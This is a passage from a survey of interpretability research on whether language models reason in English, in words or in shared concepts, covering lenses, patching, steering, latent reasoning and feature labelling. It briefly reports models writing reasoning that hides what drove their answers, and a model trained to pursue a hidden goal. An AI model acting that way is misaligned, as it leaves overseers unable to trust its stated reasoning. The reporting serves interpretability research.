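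This result has two readings. On one, the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then translates "flower" into Chinese, so it thinks in English. On the other, the middle layers represent the concept of a flower and no particular word, but the English word happens to lie nearest to it. An invented example with three numbers shows how the second could work. The first number tracks flowers, the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese, and the third holds something the model will need later:

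| List | Flowers | Language | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "flower" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Token "花" | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Middle-layer activation | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Late-layer activation | 4 | −3 | 0 |

The middle activation gives "flower" a score of 12 and "花" a score of 8, so the lens shows English even though the activation's language number is zero. "Flower" scores higher only because its token has the larger number for flowers, which might happen if that word appeared far more often in the training data. In the late activation, "flower" scores 9 and "花" scores 14. The lens also doesn't show the 9 in the last column, because neither token's list uses that number.

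Llama 2's activations seem to contain a lot that the lens doesn't show. Wendler and colleagues measured how much of an activation affects the choice of the next token. In the largest model, this stayed at about 20 per cent of the level for a typical token's own list of numbers, then rose to about 30 per cent as the answer switched to Chinese. They therefore preferred the second reading, but added that the concepts themselves are biased towards English.

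The bias towards English depends on the training text. *Do Llamas Work in English?* studied only models trained mostly on English, but *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) includes a model trained on both Japanese and English. When that model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences, English was almost absent from its middle layers. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 shifts towards English at earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese do. But these findings don't show which of the two readings is right, since a model could be reasoning in Japanese words or in concepts represented close to those words.

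### Other ways to identify the language

The amount of English that researchers find also depends on their method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with two other methods on the same activations. One was the tuned lens, which first adjusts each layer's activations so that they better predict the model's final output. The other compares each activation with the typical activations for each language and picks the closest match, without using tokens.

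On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens showed the most English, while the other two methods tended to favour the language of the question. All three generally showed less English in models better at handling many languages.

Neither alternative is clearly more accurate. The tuned lens learns to predict the final answer, so it could hide an intermediate step in English, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The third method learns from activations produced by text in each language, so it may only be detecting the language of the question. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which method is right, because nobody knows independently what language, if any, an activation is "in".

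### English nouns without English grammar

Most of these experiments had a single correct word as the answer. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) instead had four models continue sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, the paper used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent had appeared at an earlier layer.

When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". The articles "le" and "du" had no English step. In Mandarin, the share of words with an English step ranged from 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B, which learned from 23 languages, to 71 per cent in Gemma-2-27B, which learned mainly from English. Nouns and verbs often had an English step, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in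 the Llama and Aya models.

That difference counts against the simplest version of the first reading. If a model composed an English sentence and then translated it, "and" should appear before the Dutch "en", just as "lake" appears before "lac". The model seems to choose its subject matter in a code close to English and to handle much of the grammar in the language it is writing. A code without English grammar is hardly English, even if someone who thinks that models reason in English could call it a shortened English, like Vygotsky's inner speech.

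Schut and colleagues also tested what the models use by steering them, which means adding a list of numbers to the activations to push the output towards a topic. For love, for example, a researcher can calculate:

new activation = old activation + strength × (activation for "love" − activation for "hate")

Steering succeeded if the model used the intended word without producing nonsense or repeating itself. Lists made from English sentences generally worked better than lists made from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal space, lists from every language should work about equally well.

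This is stronger evidence against a neutral code than the logit lens provides, because steering changes the model's output. But it doesn't show that the code consists of English words. A list made from English sentences can steer French only if the two languages share something inside the model, and lists for the same topic from different languages were fairly similar. English may give the clearest version of a topic because the model was trained on much more English text. The result best fits concepts that are shared but shaped by English.

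Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that the common code of language models may consist of concepts rather than English words. The gender feature they found in Llama 3 supports this, because English nouns have no grammatical gender and an English sentence would have no obvious place for that information. Llama 3 learned mainly from English, yet languages shared about as many grammatical features in it as in an Aya model designed for 23 languages. The sharing therefore does not seem to depend on English dominating the training text.

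However, Brinkmann and colleagues accept that the concepts are probably biased towards English. They also found the features with a program trained mostly on English text, which might represent English distinctions best. Their conclusion is compatible with that of Schut and colleagues if the code is a set of concepts whose arrangement reflects English more than other languages.

### When English appears

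Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to test whether a model settles on English before or after it has the content of its answer. They looked for sentences that a model translates well between one pair of languages, such as Hindi into English, but badly between another, such as Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the activation at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful run, one layer at a time.

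In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, replacing one run's layer 16 activation with that of a run translating into English often made the first run answer in English too. An activation from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the patch carried the language but not the content at that layer. From layer 17, activations from the matching sentence worked better than unrelated ones. A reading test with four possible answers showed the same jump. When the patched activation came from a language in which the model had answered correctly, 22 per cent of answers were correct at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. Activations from unrelated questions never did much better than chance.

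Switching the output to a language other than English worked less often and mostly required patching at layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order: English, then content, then the other target languages. Qian and Scherrer conclude that models start from English as a default. If so, the default is something like a setting, separate from the concept of a flower or a book, and the lens might show "flower" because both are present.

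But in the runs that supplied the English activations, the model had been prompted to translate into English. The patch may have carried that instruction, so the experiment is better evidence that models can switch to English early than that they start in English. In Llama 2, Dumas and colleagues had also transferred Italian as the output language before they transferred the concept, which suggests that the order depends on the model and the prompt.

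### Shared but not neutral

Two languages share a space if a model maps their words for the same thing to the same point in it. The space is neutral only if the distances between points don't depend on which languages the model learned, so a space can be shared without being neutral. Hindi, for example, has one word for a father's elder brother ("tau") and another for his younger brother ("chacha"), while English calls both "uncle". A model trained mostly on English might put the two concepts very close together. The Hindi words and their English paraphrases could still map to the same two points, so patching between the languages would work, but English would have determined the distance between those points.

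Comparing existing models can't show how much a language affects the arrangement of concepts, because the models also differ in size, design and training text. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, therefore trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each that differed only in the languages they learned. Some learned only English, and others learned English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. They then examined whether the second language had changed the arrangement of concepts in English.

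They first rotated one model's representations to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 other English concepts, from areas such as family, food and religion, on 50 contrasts, including red versus white. In each model, a contrast defines a line from one word to the other, and every concept has a position along it. "Wedding dress" might lie near the white end in an English-only model but closer to red in a model that has also learned another language.

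For each contrast, the disagreement between models A and B is:

disagreement(A, B) = average over the 1,000 concepts of |position in A − position in B|

Even two English-only models disagree somewhat if they start training from different random numbers, so the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

excess = disagreement(English-only, bilingual) − average disagreement between English-only models

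An excess of zero would mean that adding a language made no more difference than a new random start. Every bilingual model trained for 1,500 steps on English, or about 50 million tokens, and for another 1,500 on its second language. The English-only models trained for either 1,500 or 3,000 steps. The median excess was above zero in all four comparisons:

| What the two models had in common | English documents | Median excess |
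|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 0.32 |

When total training was equal, the English-only model had seen twice as much English, which might explain some of the larger differences. When the amount of English was equal, the bilingual model had trained for twice as long. Neither explanation applies to both comparisons, which makes an effect of the second language more plausible.

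The excess was close to zero in the lists that tokens start with. On average it peaked in the middle layers, where patching experiments have found shared concepts. Two second languages could also move the same concept in opposite directions, one towards red and the other towards white. This resembles the case of the Belgian bilinguals, whose two languages had influenced each other's names for containers.

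The effect is small, however. The average disagreement between English-only models was 2.26 after the shorter training and 3.20 after the longer, so the excesses are only about 7 to 17 per cent of ordinary variation. These baselines come from three pairs of English-only models at each length. If those pairs happened to be unusually alike, every bilingual model would appear to have an excess. Each combination of languages was also trained from only one random start.

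The researchers chose the contrasts themselves, such as rice versus bread and dragon versus eagle. They fixed the list before seeing any results, but another list could give a larger or smaller effect. The effect also does not seem to be especially cultural, since 100 ordinary physical words, including names of body parts, had an average excess of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the main concepts.

It is also unclear whether the result applies to larger models. Llama-3.1-70B has more than 200 times as many parameters as these models, which gives it more capacity to represent languages separately. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test what their models write, so a shift in the position of "wedding dress" might not change what the models write about weddings.

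### Uncles, sugar bowls and Korean emotions

If English shapes a model's concepts, the clearest effects should appear where English lacks a word. Tests of such cases are still rare. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) reports finding no large collection of untranslatable sentences suitable for experiments, and begins to build one.

Family terms are easier to test because each has a precise definition. In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) asked five models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The prompts described each relationship in English, such as "my father's elder brother". GLM-5.1 used the correct term 72 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-OSS-120B used the correct term 36 per cent of the time, but picked it from four options 91 per cent of the time.

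That gap doesn't prove that the model has the concepts but fails to use them. The wrong options were not chosen to be close relatives, so a model could often pick the right one without distinguishing an elder uncle from a younger one. The scoring also accepted only listed spellings in the language's own script. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all 162 of its Korean messages in Latin letters, so every one counted as wrong.

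English is at most part of the explanation for these errors. In Hindi, the five models together were 43 percentage points more accurate for relatives on the father's side than for the matching relatives on the mother's side. In Korean, the average difference was only 4 points. In one Hindi error, GPT-OSS-120B addressed a mother's mother with the word for a father's mother. English uses "grandmother" for both, which might lead a model to confuse them but doesn't explain why it would favor the father's side. The models may have seen the paternal words more often in Hindi text.

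*PerCul* (2025), a test of Persian culture based on short stories, provides some evidence against the idea that models turn everything into English words. Accuracy fell by 6.6 to 14.5 per cent when the researchers translated the stories into English. If the models already converted Persian into English internally, translating the stories should have done little harm. Some distinctions were lost in translation. Persian has different words for the bowls that hold powdered sugar, sugar cubes and crystal sugar, but all three became "sugar bowl" in English. However, 54 per cent of the failures examined came from accurate translations. Reading in Persian may also help a model retrieve facts about Iran, much as speaking Russian helped emigrants recall their years in Russia.

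These tests compare only what models write. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, instead looked at the activations for emotion words in models trained on Korean and English. They compared words that have a single-word equivalent in the other language with 19 Korean and 27 English words that don't, such as "lovesick". Words without an equivalent were usually further from their closest match in the other language. This was true in 94 per cent of 4,000 versions of the analysis for Korean words and 97 per cent for English ones, though all the versions reused the same few words.

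A classifier based on these distances could also separate the two groups fairly well. Given one Korean word of each kind, it would pick out the one without an equivalent about 81 per cent of the time. The figure for English words was 76 per cent. The models had therefore not simply given each Korean emotion the meaning of the nearest English word. But Jung and colleagues used activations only from the first layer and the last few, where they are most closely tied to particular words. The Korean distinctions could still be weaker in the middle layers, where the influence of English seems to be strongest.

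## Whether language models reason in words

Most of the experiments inside language models concerned single concepts, such as a mill or a flower. Reasoning combines several concepts over more than one step, and a model could carry out those steps in three ways. If someone asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model can write "Spiders spin webs, and a spider has eight legs" before it answers. It can also answer immediately, using an activation that researchers can read as the word "spider". Or it might reach "eight" through activations that match no word. Only the written sentence is clearly natural language. The activation that researchers can read as "spider" could be a kind of silent word, or a wordless concept whose nearest label is "spider".

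### Language skill and reasoning skill

In 2024 Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues argued that language models had largely mastered language but not thought. They distinguished formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using language to do things such as reason or work out what someone else believes. Some people with aphasia lose their grammar but can still reason, whereas the models of the time seemed fluent but unreliable at reasoning. Mahowald's group concluded that fluent writing is poor evidence that a model can reason, and that bad reasoning is poor evidence that it hasn't learned the language.

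This description of what models can do is now out of date. Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and proof-checking programs have confirmed some of the proofs. Fluent wording can't make an invalid proof pass these checks, so these models can clearly reason about mathematics. But the distinction between the two kinds of competence still holds. Mahowald's group had said that functional skills often required special training or outside tools, and companies have since trained models specifically to reason and given them such tools. A model could also have both kinds of competence and use different mechanisms for them, as people seem to. A checked proof doesn't show where the reasoning took place either, because the checker examines only the finished proof, not the text or activations that led to it.

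### What written reasoning contributes

Language models usually do better on hard problems when they write out a chain of thought before answering. The words may help by recording intermediate results, as notes do for someone doing a long sum. Writing may also help because each new token gives the model another pass through its layers, whatever the token is. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small models to write rows of dots before answering. On some artificial tasks, the dots let the models solve problems that they couldn't solve when they answered immediately.

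Written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues from evidence of this kind that researchers should assume by default that models reason in their activations, and that the text is only a partial report. In some experiments, for example, researchers could tell from a model's activations whether an intermediate answer was right before the model had finished writing it. Wang treats the view as a working hypothesis, because most experiments change the text, the activations and the amount of computation at once. Wang also makes an exception for tasks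 in which the answer depends on the written steps by design, as when a model writes a program for a separate solver to run. This exception may cover a lot of difficult reasoning. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute in one pass, so a long calculation has to leave some record for later passes to use.

If the words contribute to the reasoning, it may matter which language they are in. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo note in *Thinking Without Words* (2026) that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that learned to reason through rewards for correct answers, improved even though it mixed languages in its reasoning. When its makers rewarded a later version for keeping to one language, that version's scores fell slightly. In 2025 Jirui Qi and colleagues took models that often switched to English and prompted them to reason in the user's language. This made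 the reasoning easier for users to follow but the answers less accurate. A little extra training reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it.

So the language in which a model writes its reasoning affects its accuracy, which parallels the influence claim. The most likely cause is that models are trained on far more worked solutions in English than in most other languages. Similarly, a student who takes notes in a second language they know poorly may make more mistakes, even if the notes are only an aid.

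### Reasoning in invented tokens

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *The Latent Space* that most tokens in written reasoning keep the text grammatical and on topic but add little to the argument. Ramji and colleagues tried to do without them by giving models 64 new tokens, with labels such as F and BB, that had no meaning at first.

In the first stage of training, a model read a problem, a written solution, a string of the new tokens and the answer. The researchers prevented the answer from drawing on the written solution directly, so anything useful in the solution had to pass through the new tokens. The model then practised producing the tokens from the problem alone. Finally, it received rewards for good answers. The results for one model, Qwen3-8B, on a set of 500 mathematics problems were:

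| Training | Correct answers (%) | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and answers only | 85.8 | 394 |
| Written reasoning, then rewards | 92.6 | 1,671 |
| Invented tokens, then rewards | 90.8 | 144 |

The model with invented tokens wrote 11.6 times less than the one with written reasoning and scored 1.8 percentage points lower. The model with invented tokens did slightly better on tests of following instructions and of combining facts from several documents. In a separate test, scrambling the order of the invented tokens lowered the mathematics score from 90.6 to 82.8 per cent, so the model was using them for more than extra passes through its layers.

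This is good evidence that a model can replace most of its written sentences with something that isn't a natural language. The gain is modest, though, because a model trained only on problems and answers already solved 85.8 per cent. The invented tokens also got their meanings from written solutions, much as a child might learn to count in words before using a mental abacus. The activations at those tokens could still encode words such as "distance", even though the tokens don't.

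### Feeding an activation back

Latent reasoning removes tokens from the intermediate steps. In Coconut, a method Shibo Hao and colleagues released in December 2024, the model's final activation becomes the next input, in place of the list of numbers for a chosen token. After a set number of these latent steps, the model goes back to writing tokens. Training starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with latent ones.

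The hope was that one activation could hold several possibilities at once, while a token commits the model to one. Coconut's designers tested it on logic puzzles with made-up words, along these lines:

- Sam is a lorp.
- All lorps are mibs, and all lorps are also tands.
- All mibs are quens.
- Which is Sam, a quen or a drell?

In a logic puzzle with invented words, a lorp might be both a mib and a tand, with only "mib" leading to the answer. A model that reasons in writing has to pick one to try. A latent reasoning step, which isn't put into words, could in principle follow both, and Hao's group reported signs that this happened.

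Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, checked whether the latent steps were doing any work by removing them. They used four existing models that they had adapted to Coconut. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Trained to reason in writing | Trained with latent steps | Same model, latent steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
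| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The latent steps were almost useless. The activations already favoured the final answer at the first latent step, so the models had apparently learned to find the answer while reading the question and then copy it from one latent step to the next.

Small models trained on the task from scratch behaved differently. On a simplified version of the puzzle, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent without its latent steps. Average accuracy over three training runs of such a model fell from 96.0 to 30.9 per cent. The model's activations gave most weight to the correct next step but kept some for the alternatives, as Coconut's designers had hoped. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that ordinary training discourages models from keeping alternatives open, because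 it rewards them for settling on one next token.

They found a similar problem with Soft Thinking, a method that feeds a weighted mixture of the most likely tokens back into the model and needs no extra training. In QwQ-32B, a much larger model, replacing the mixture with the single most likely token hardly changed the activations. The mixtures usually consisted almost entirely of that token. When they contained more, the other tokens were often punctuation marks or prepositions rather than tokens representing different lines of reasoning.

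Seddik and Fard (2026) tested six other latent methods in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* In one test, they replaced a stretch of written reasoning with a latent state and checked whether the model's next words stayed equally likely. They also tested whether the state left out irrelevant details, distinguished between different answers and was unaffected by wording. The three methods that need no extra training failed every test. The three that do were generally better substitutes for the text, but none passed all the tests. For now, the invented tokens are stronger evidence than these latent steps that a model can reason without writing words.

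### The Jacobian lens

A model that uses none of these methods can still take some steps between reading a question and writing the first word of its answer. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a way to look for these steps, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). They applied it mostly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

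The logit lens scores a middle activation as if it were the final one. That can mislead, because later layers may move information from one part of the activation to another. The Jacobian lens first estimates what the later layers will do. Apart from some rescaling, it works like this:

average effect = average of (change in final activation ÷ small change in this layer's activation)

word scores = token lists × (average effect × activation)

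The average covers a thousand texts and, within each text, the final activations at the same position and later ones. A high score means that the activation would tend, across many contexts, to make the model write that token now or later, so a token can score highly even if the model isn't about to write it.

Suppose a middle-layer activation is (0, 4), the token "spider" has the list (3, 0), and "web" has (0, 1). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 and "web" a score of 4. Suppose also that each unit in the activation's second position usually adds half a unit to the first position of the final activation and nothing to the second. The Jacobian lens then converts (0, 4) to (2, 0) before scoring it, so "spider" gets 6 and "web" gets 0.

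The lens finds one pattern of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Typically about 25 of these patterns are noticeably active at a time in the middle layers, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee's team compares them to a global workspace, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) regard as the basis of consciousness. The team takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

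### A spider, an ant and a Chinese antonym

The researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. They then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" patterns each activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

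The "spider" pattern might have contained some of the number 8, in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of intermediate concepts with swaps of the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model's layers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Intermediate results also appeared before the answer when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens ranked 21 highest at one depth, 42 a little later and 49 only near the end.

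In another test, the team asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "小" (small), and it answered "大" (big). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the team replaced the patterns for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered "长" (long). The lens also showed the word "Chinese", so the model may have represented the output language separately from the meaning. Gurnee's team suggests that the model "in some sense" thinks in English.

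This goes beyond what the logit lens could show, because the model used the pattern labelled "big" to produce its answer. But most of that pattern may represent a concept of bigness that English and Chinese share, with only a small part specific to English. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, raises this possibility and the one from the flower example, that English tokens tend to score higher. To separate the explanations, researchers could swap only the part of the pattern that "big" doesn't share with "大".

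### The word-aligned part and the rest

The team also tested whether word patterns matter more than the rest of an activation. For each of many concepts, such as soccer, they recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for a hundred other topics. They split the result into the best combination of up to 16 word patterns and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and swapped either the word-pattern part or the remainder for that of a different sport.

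For two-step questions like the one about the spider, they measured the intermediate concept from other prompts that implied it, and allowed up to 25 word patterns. In a third condition of each test, they swapped the remainder while holding the relevant word patterns at their original values:

| | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the word patterns | 6–7% | 10–15% |
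| Success when swapping the word patterns | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success when swapping the remainder, word patterns held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, a swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely next tokens. In the two-step test, the new answer had to be the most likely one.

A small part of the representation had most of the effect on the answer. The results in the third condition suggest that even the rest worked mainly by changing the word patterns in later layers.

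Many other tasks didn't depend on these patterns. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and noticed a French sentence that the researchers had slipped into the text. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so seeing a word there doesn't prove that the model is using it.

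The model could also use information that the lens didn't show. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, though the lens showed no numbers. When the team asked it how long the lines were, the lens did show numbers, and changing them changed the answer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes the Spanish result as two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for reporting and flexible reasoning.

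Finally, the team removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The model still judged the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but in the strongest version its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, which suggests that written steps can replace silent ones.

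### Whether the model thinks in words

Anthropic's own summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), likens these results to the way some people think in words without saying them aloud. But the lens can detect only patterns aligned with words, because it computes one pattern for each token. If the model reasoned partly in wordless concepts, the lens would miss them or show the nearest words. It also has no single pattern for a concept that takes several tokens to name.

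The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a related objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. He argues that the mathematics of the lens selects for what the model can report, so it isn't surprising that the patterns it finds are reportable. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises another of Hoel's points, that the older logit lens already captures much of the same structure.

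Gurnee's team accepts both points in part. They expected the patterns to affect what the model reports, but the method did not guarantee that replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" would change the number of legs in the model's answer. They also found the logit lens useful, though less reliable in earlier layers. In a model that colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal, the Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias", while the logit lens showed neither.

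The comparison with the remainder is the team's best answer to the objection that they looked only for words, because they measured the concepts themselves without the lens. If most of the reasoning relied on wordless patterns, swapping the remainder should have worked better than it did. But the tasks favoured word patterns, since every answer was a word or a number. In the naming test, the team also scaled both parts to the same strength, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes at its natural size. And the remainder contains everything the lens missed, so a useful wordless pattern could be hard to detect among the irrelevant information.

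Many of the swaps failed. In a test that used the same swap for different questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled the swap's strength. Failures were most common when the lens showed the original concept only weakly, as it often did with number words. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the lens may have the wrong patterns for them.

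The outside reviewers regard the experiments as strong evidence that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but they consider the vocabulary only an approximate guide to its contents. They repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model whose vocabulary has single tokens for some whole phrases. When the model read an ambiguous line of English, such as "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, the lens showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean". Soon afterwards it showed "song" or "poem". Weakening those tokens' patterns seemed to make the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. The finding is preliminary, but it counts against the idea that models in general think in English. It also suggests that the lens might have missed the same step in a model without such a token.

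Gurnee's team offers a reason why words might have a special role in a language model. The model's output is all tokens and its input is mostly tokens, so intermediate results in a similar form need little conversion. If this is right, models that also generate images might develop a visual counterpart to the word patterns. The explanation also implies that human thinking should be less tied to words than a language model's, because people act with their bodies as well as their voices.

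The medium claim requires the model to think in sentences, and it might not do so even if every intermediate result were a word. The lens produces a list, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", with no grammar connecting the items. Gurnee's team thinks the model may well combine the words in some structured way that the lens can't detect, and McCoy and colleagues found that other models keep track of which word plays which role.

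## Describing in words what a model represents

The Jacobian lens starts with a word and finds the pattern of activations that matches it. More often, researchers start with a pattern that a model has learned and look for words to describe it. The pattern may be a feature from a sparse autoencoder, or it may be a neuron, which is a single unit inside a layer that produces one number at each token position. The description translates something that isn't a sentence into English, and the translation can be good or bad.

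### Writing and testing a label

Labelling a feature or neuron usually takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record how strongly the feature activates at each token.
2. Collect the passages that activate it most.
3. Ask a person or a language model to describe briefly what they have in common.
4. Give someone else, or another model, only the description and ask where the feature will activate in new text.
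5. Compare these predictions with the real activations.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated the procedure by having GPT-4 describe neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues checked some of the descriptions and found high error rates, even among those the method had rated best.

Labels of this kind are now easy to find. Neuronpedia, a website that displays features from openly available models, shows one feature of Qwen3-32B with the label "clamping", which a small Google model wrote. The page draws on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each. "Clamping" could refer to tightening a vice or to keeping a number within limits in a program, so a reader has to read the passages to find out which.

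A label can also fit the strongest cases and fail on the rest. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic. It responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. It also often responds where the next word is "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Some invented activations show how this affects a test of the label "Titanic":

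| Text | Activation | Does "Titanic" predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Titanic struck an iceberg | 10 | Yes |
| They met aboard the Titanic | 9 | Yes |
| The voyage to New York took six days | 3 | No |
| Steam engines powered the new mills | 2 | No |
| She untied the rope and climbed into the … | 2 | No |
| Shares fell on Tuesday | 0 | Yes |

The label is always right for activations above 5 but misses three out of five activations above zero, so its measured accuracy depends on which activations a researcher tests. Features from sparse autoencoders have the same problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, features that researchers had taken to mean "God" could also activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no obvious connection to God.

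Weak activations may have little effect on the model's predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in most of the layers' units in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. The label "Titanic" could therefore be a fair description of what the neuron contributes, even if it is a poor guide to when the neuron is active. An average over ordinary text could still hide a few cases in which a weak activation is important.

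The text that activates a neuron can also differ from the neuron's effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the model towards writing "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron's automated label, which is based on the texts that activate it, does not mention John. "John" would be a better label, but it would describe a word rather than a concept, because the evangelist and the program share only the name.

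### Meanings that no single word expresses

Some methods, such as the Jacobian lens, can find only concepts that fit into one token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that this leaves out many important concepts, though it describes extensions for phrases. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, found that for most models, less than 1 per cent of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary are single tokens. Many entries are rare words, so the problem is smaller in everyday text.

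Adding or averaging the lists of numbers for a word's tokens loses the tokens' order, which can change the word. In Gemma 2, "ad" followed by "mit" makes the English "admit", but "mit" followed by "ad" makes the Spanish "mitad", which means "half". Valois and colleagues instead represent a word as an ordered series of lists, and a concept as the average of such series for words that share a meaning.

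A phrase can name a concept that needs several tokens, but a category that people don't use at all is harder to describe. To avoid starting from human categories, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, grouped activations by how close together they were, then had a language model label the groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 45 per cent of the groups reflected grammar or the form of words, and about 46 per cent reflected meaning. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53 and 40 per cent. Across the models they studied, more than half of token positions typically belonged to no group. The labelling model could mark a group as "unclear", but it had no way to mark one as a sensible category that people don't have.

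### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn a model's concepts without words for them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's activations for concepts that human players lacked.

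They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with sequences it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a list of numbers, mostly zeros, that met this condition at each step:

list × activation in preferred sequence ≥ list × activation in rejected sequence

A list that meets the condition marks something AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.

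Most of the lists were not useful, so the researchers filtered them. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of those left because patterns from human games could reproduce them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

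Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. They first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never gave them a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

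| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

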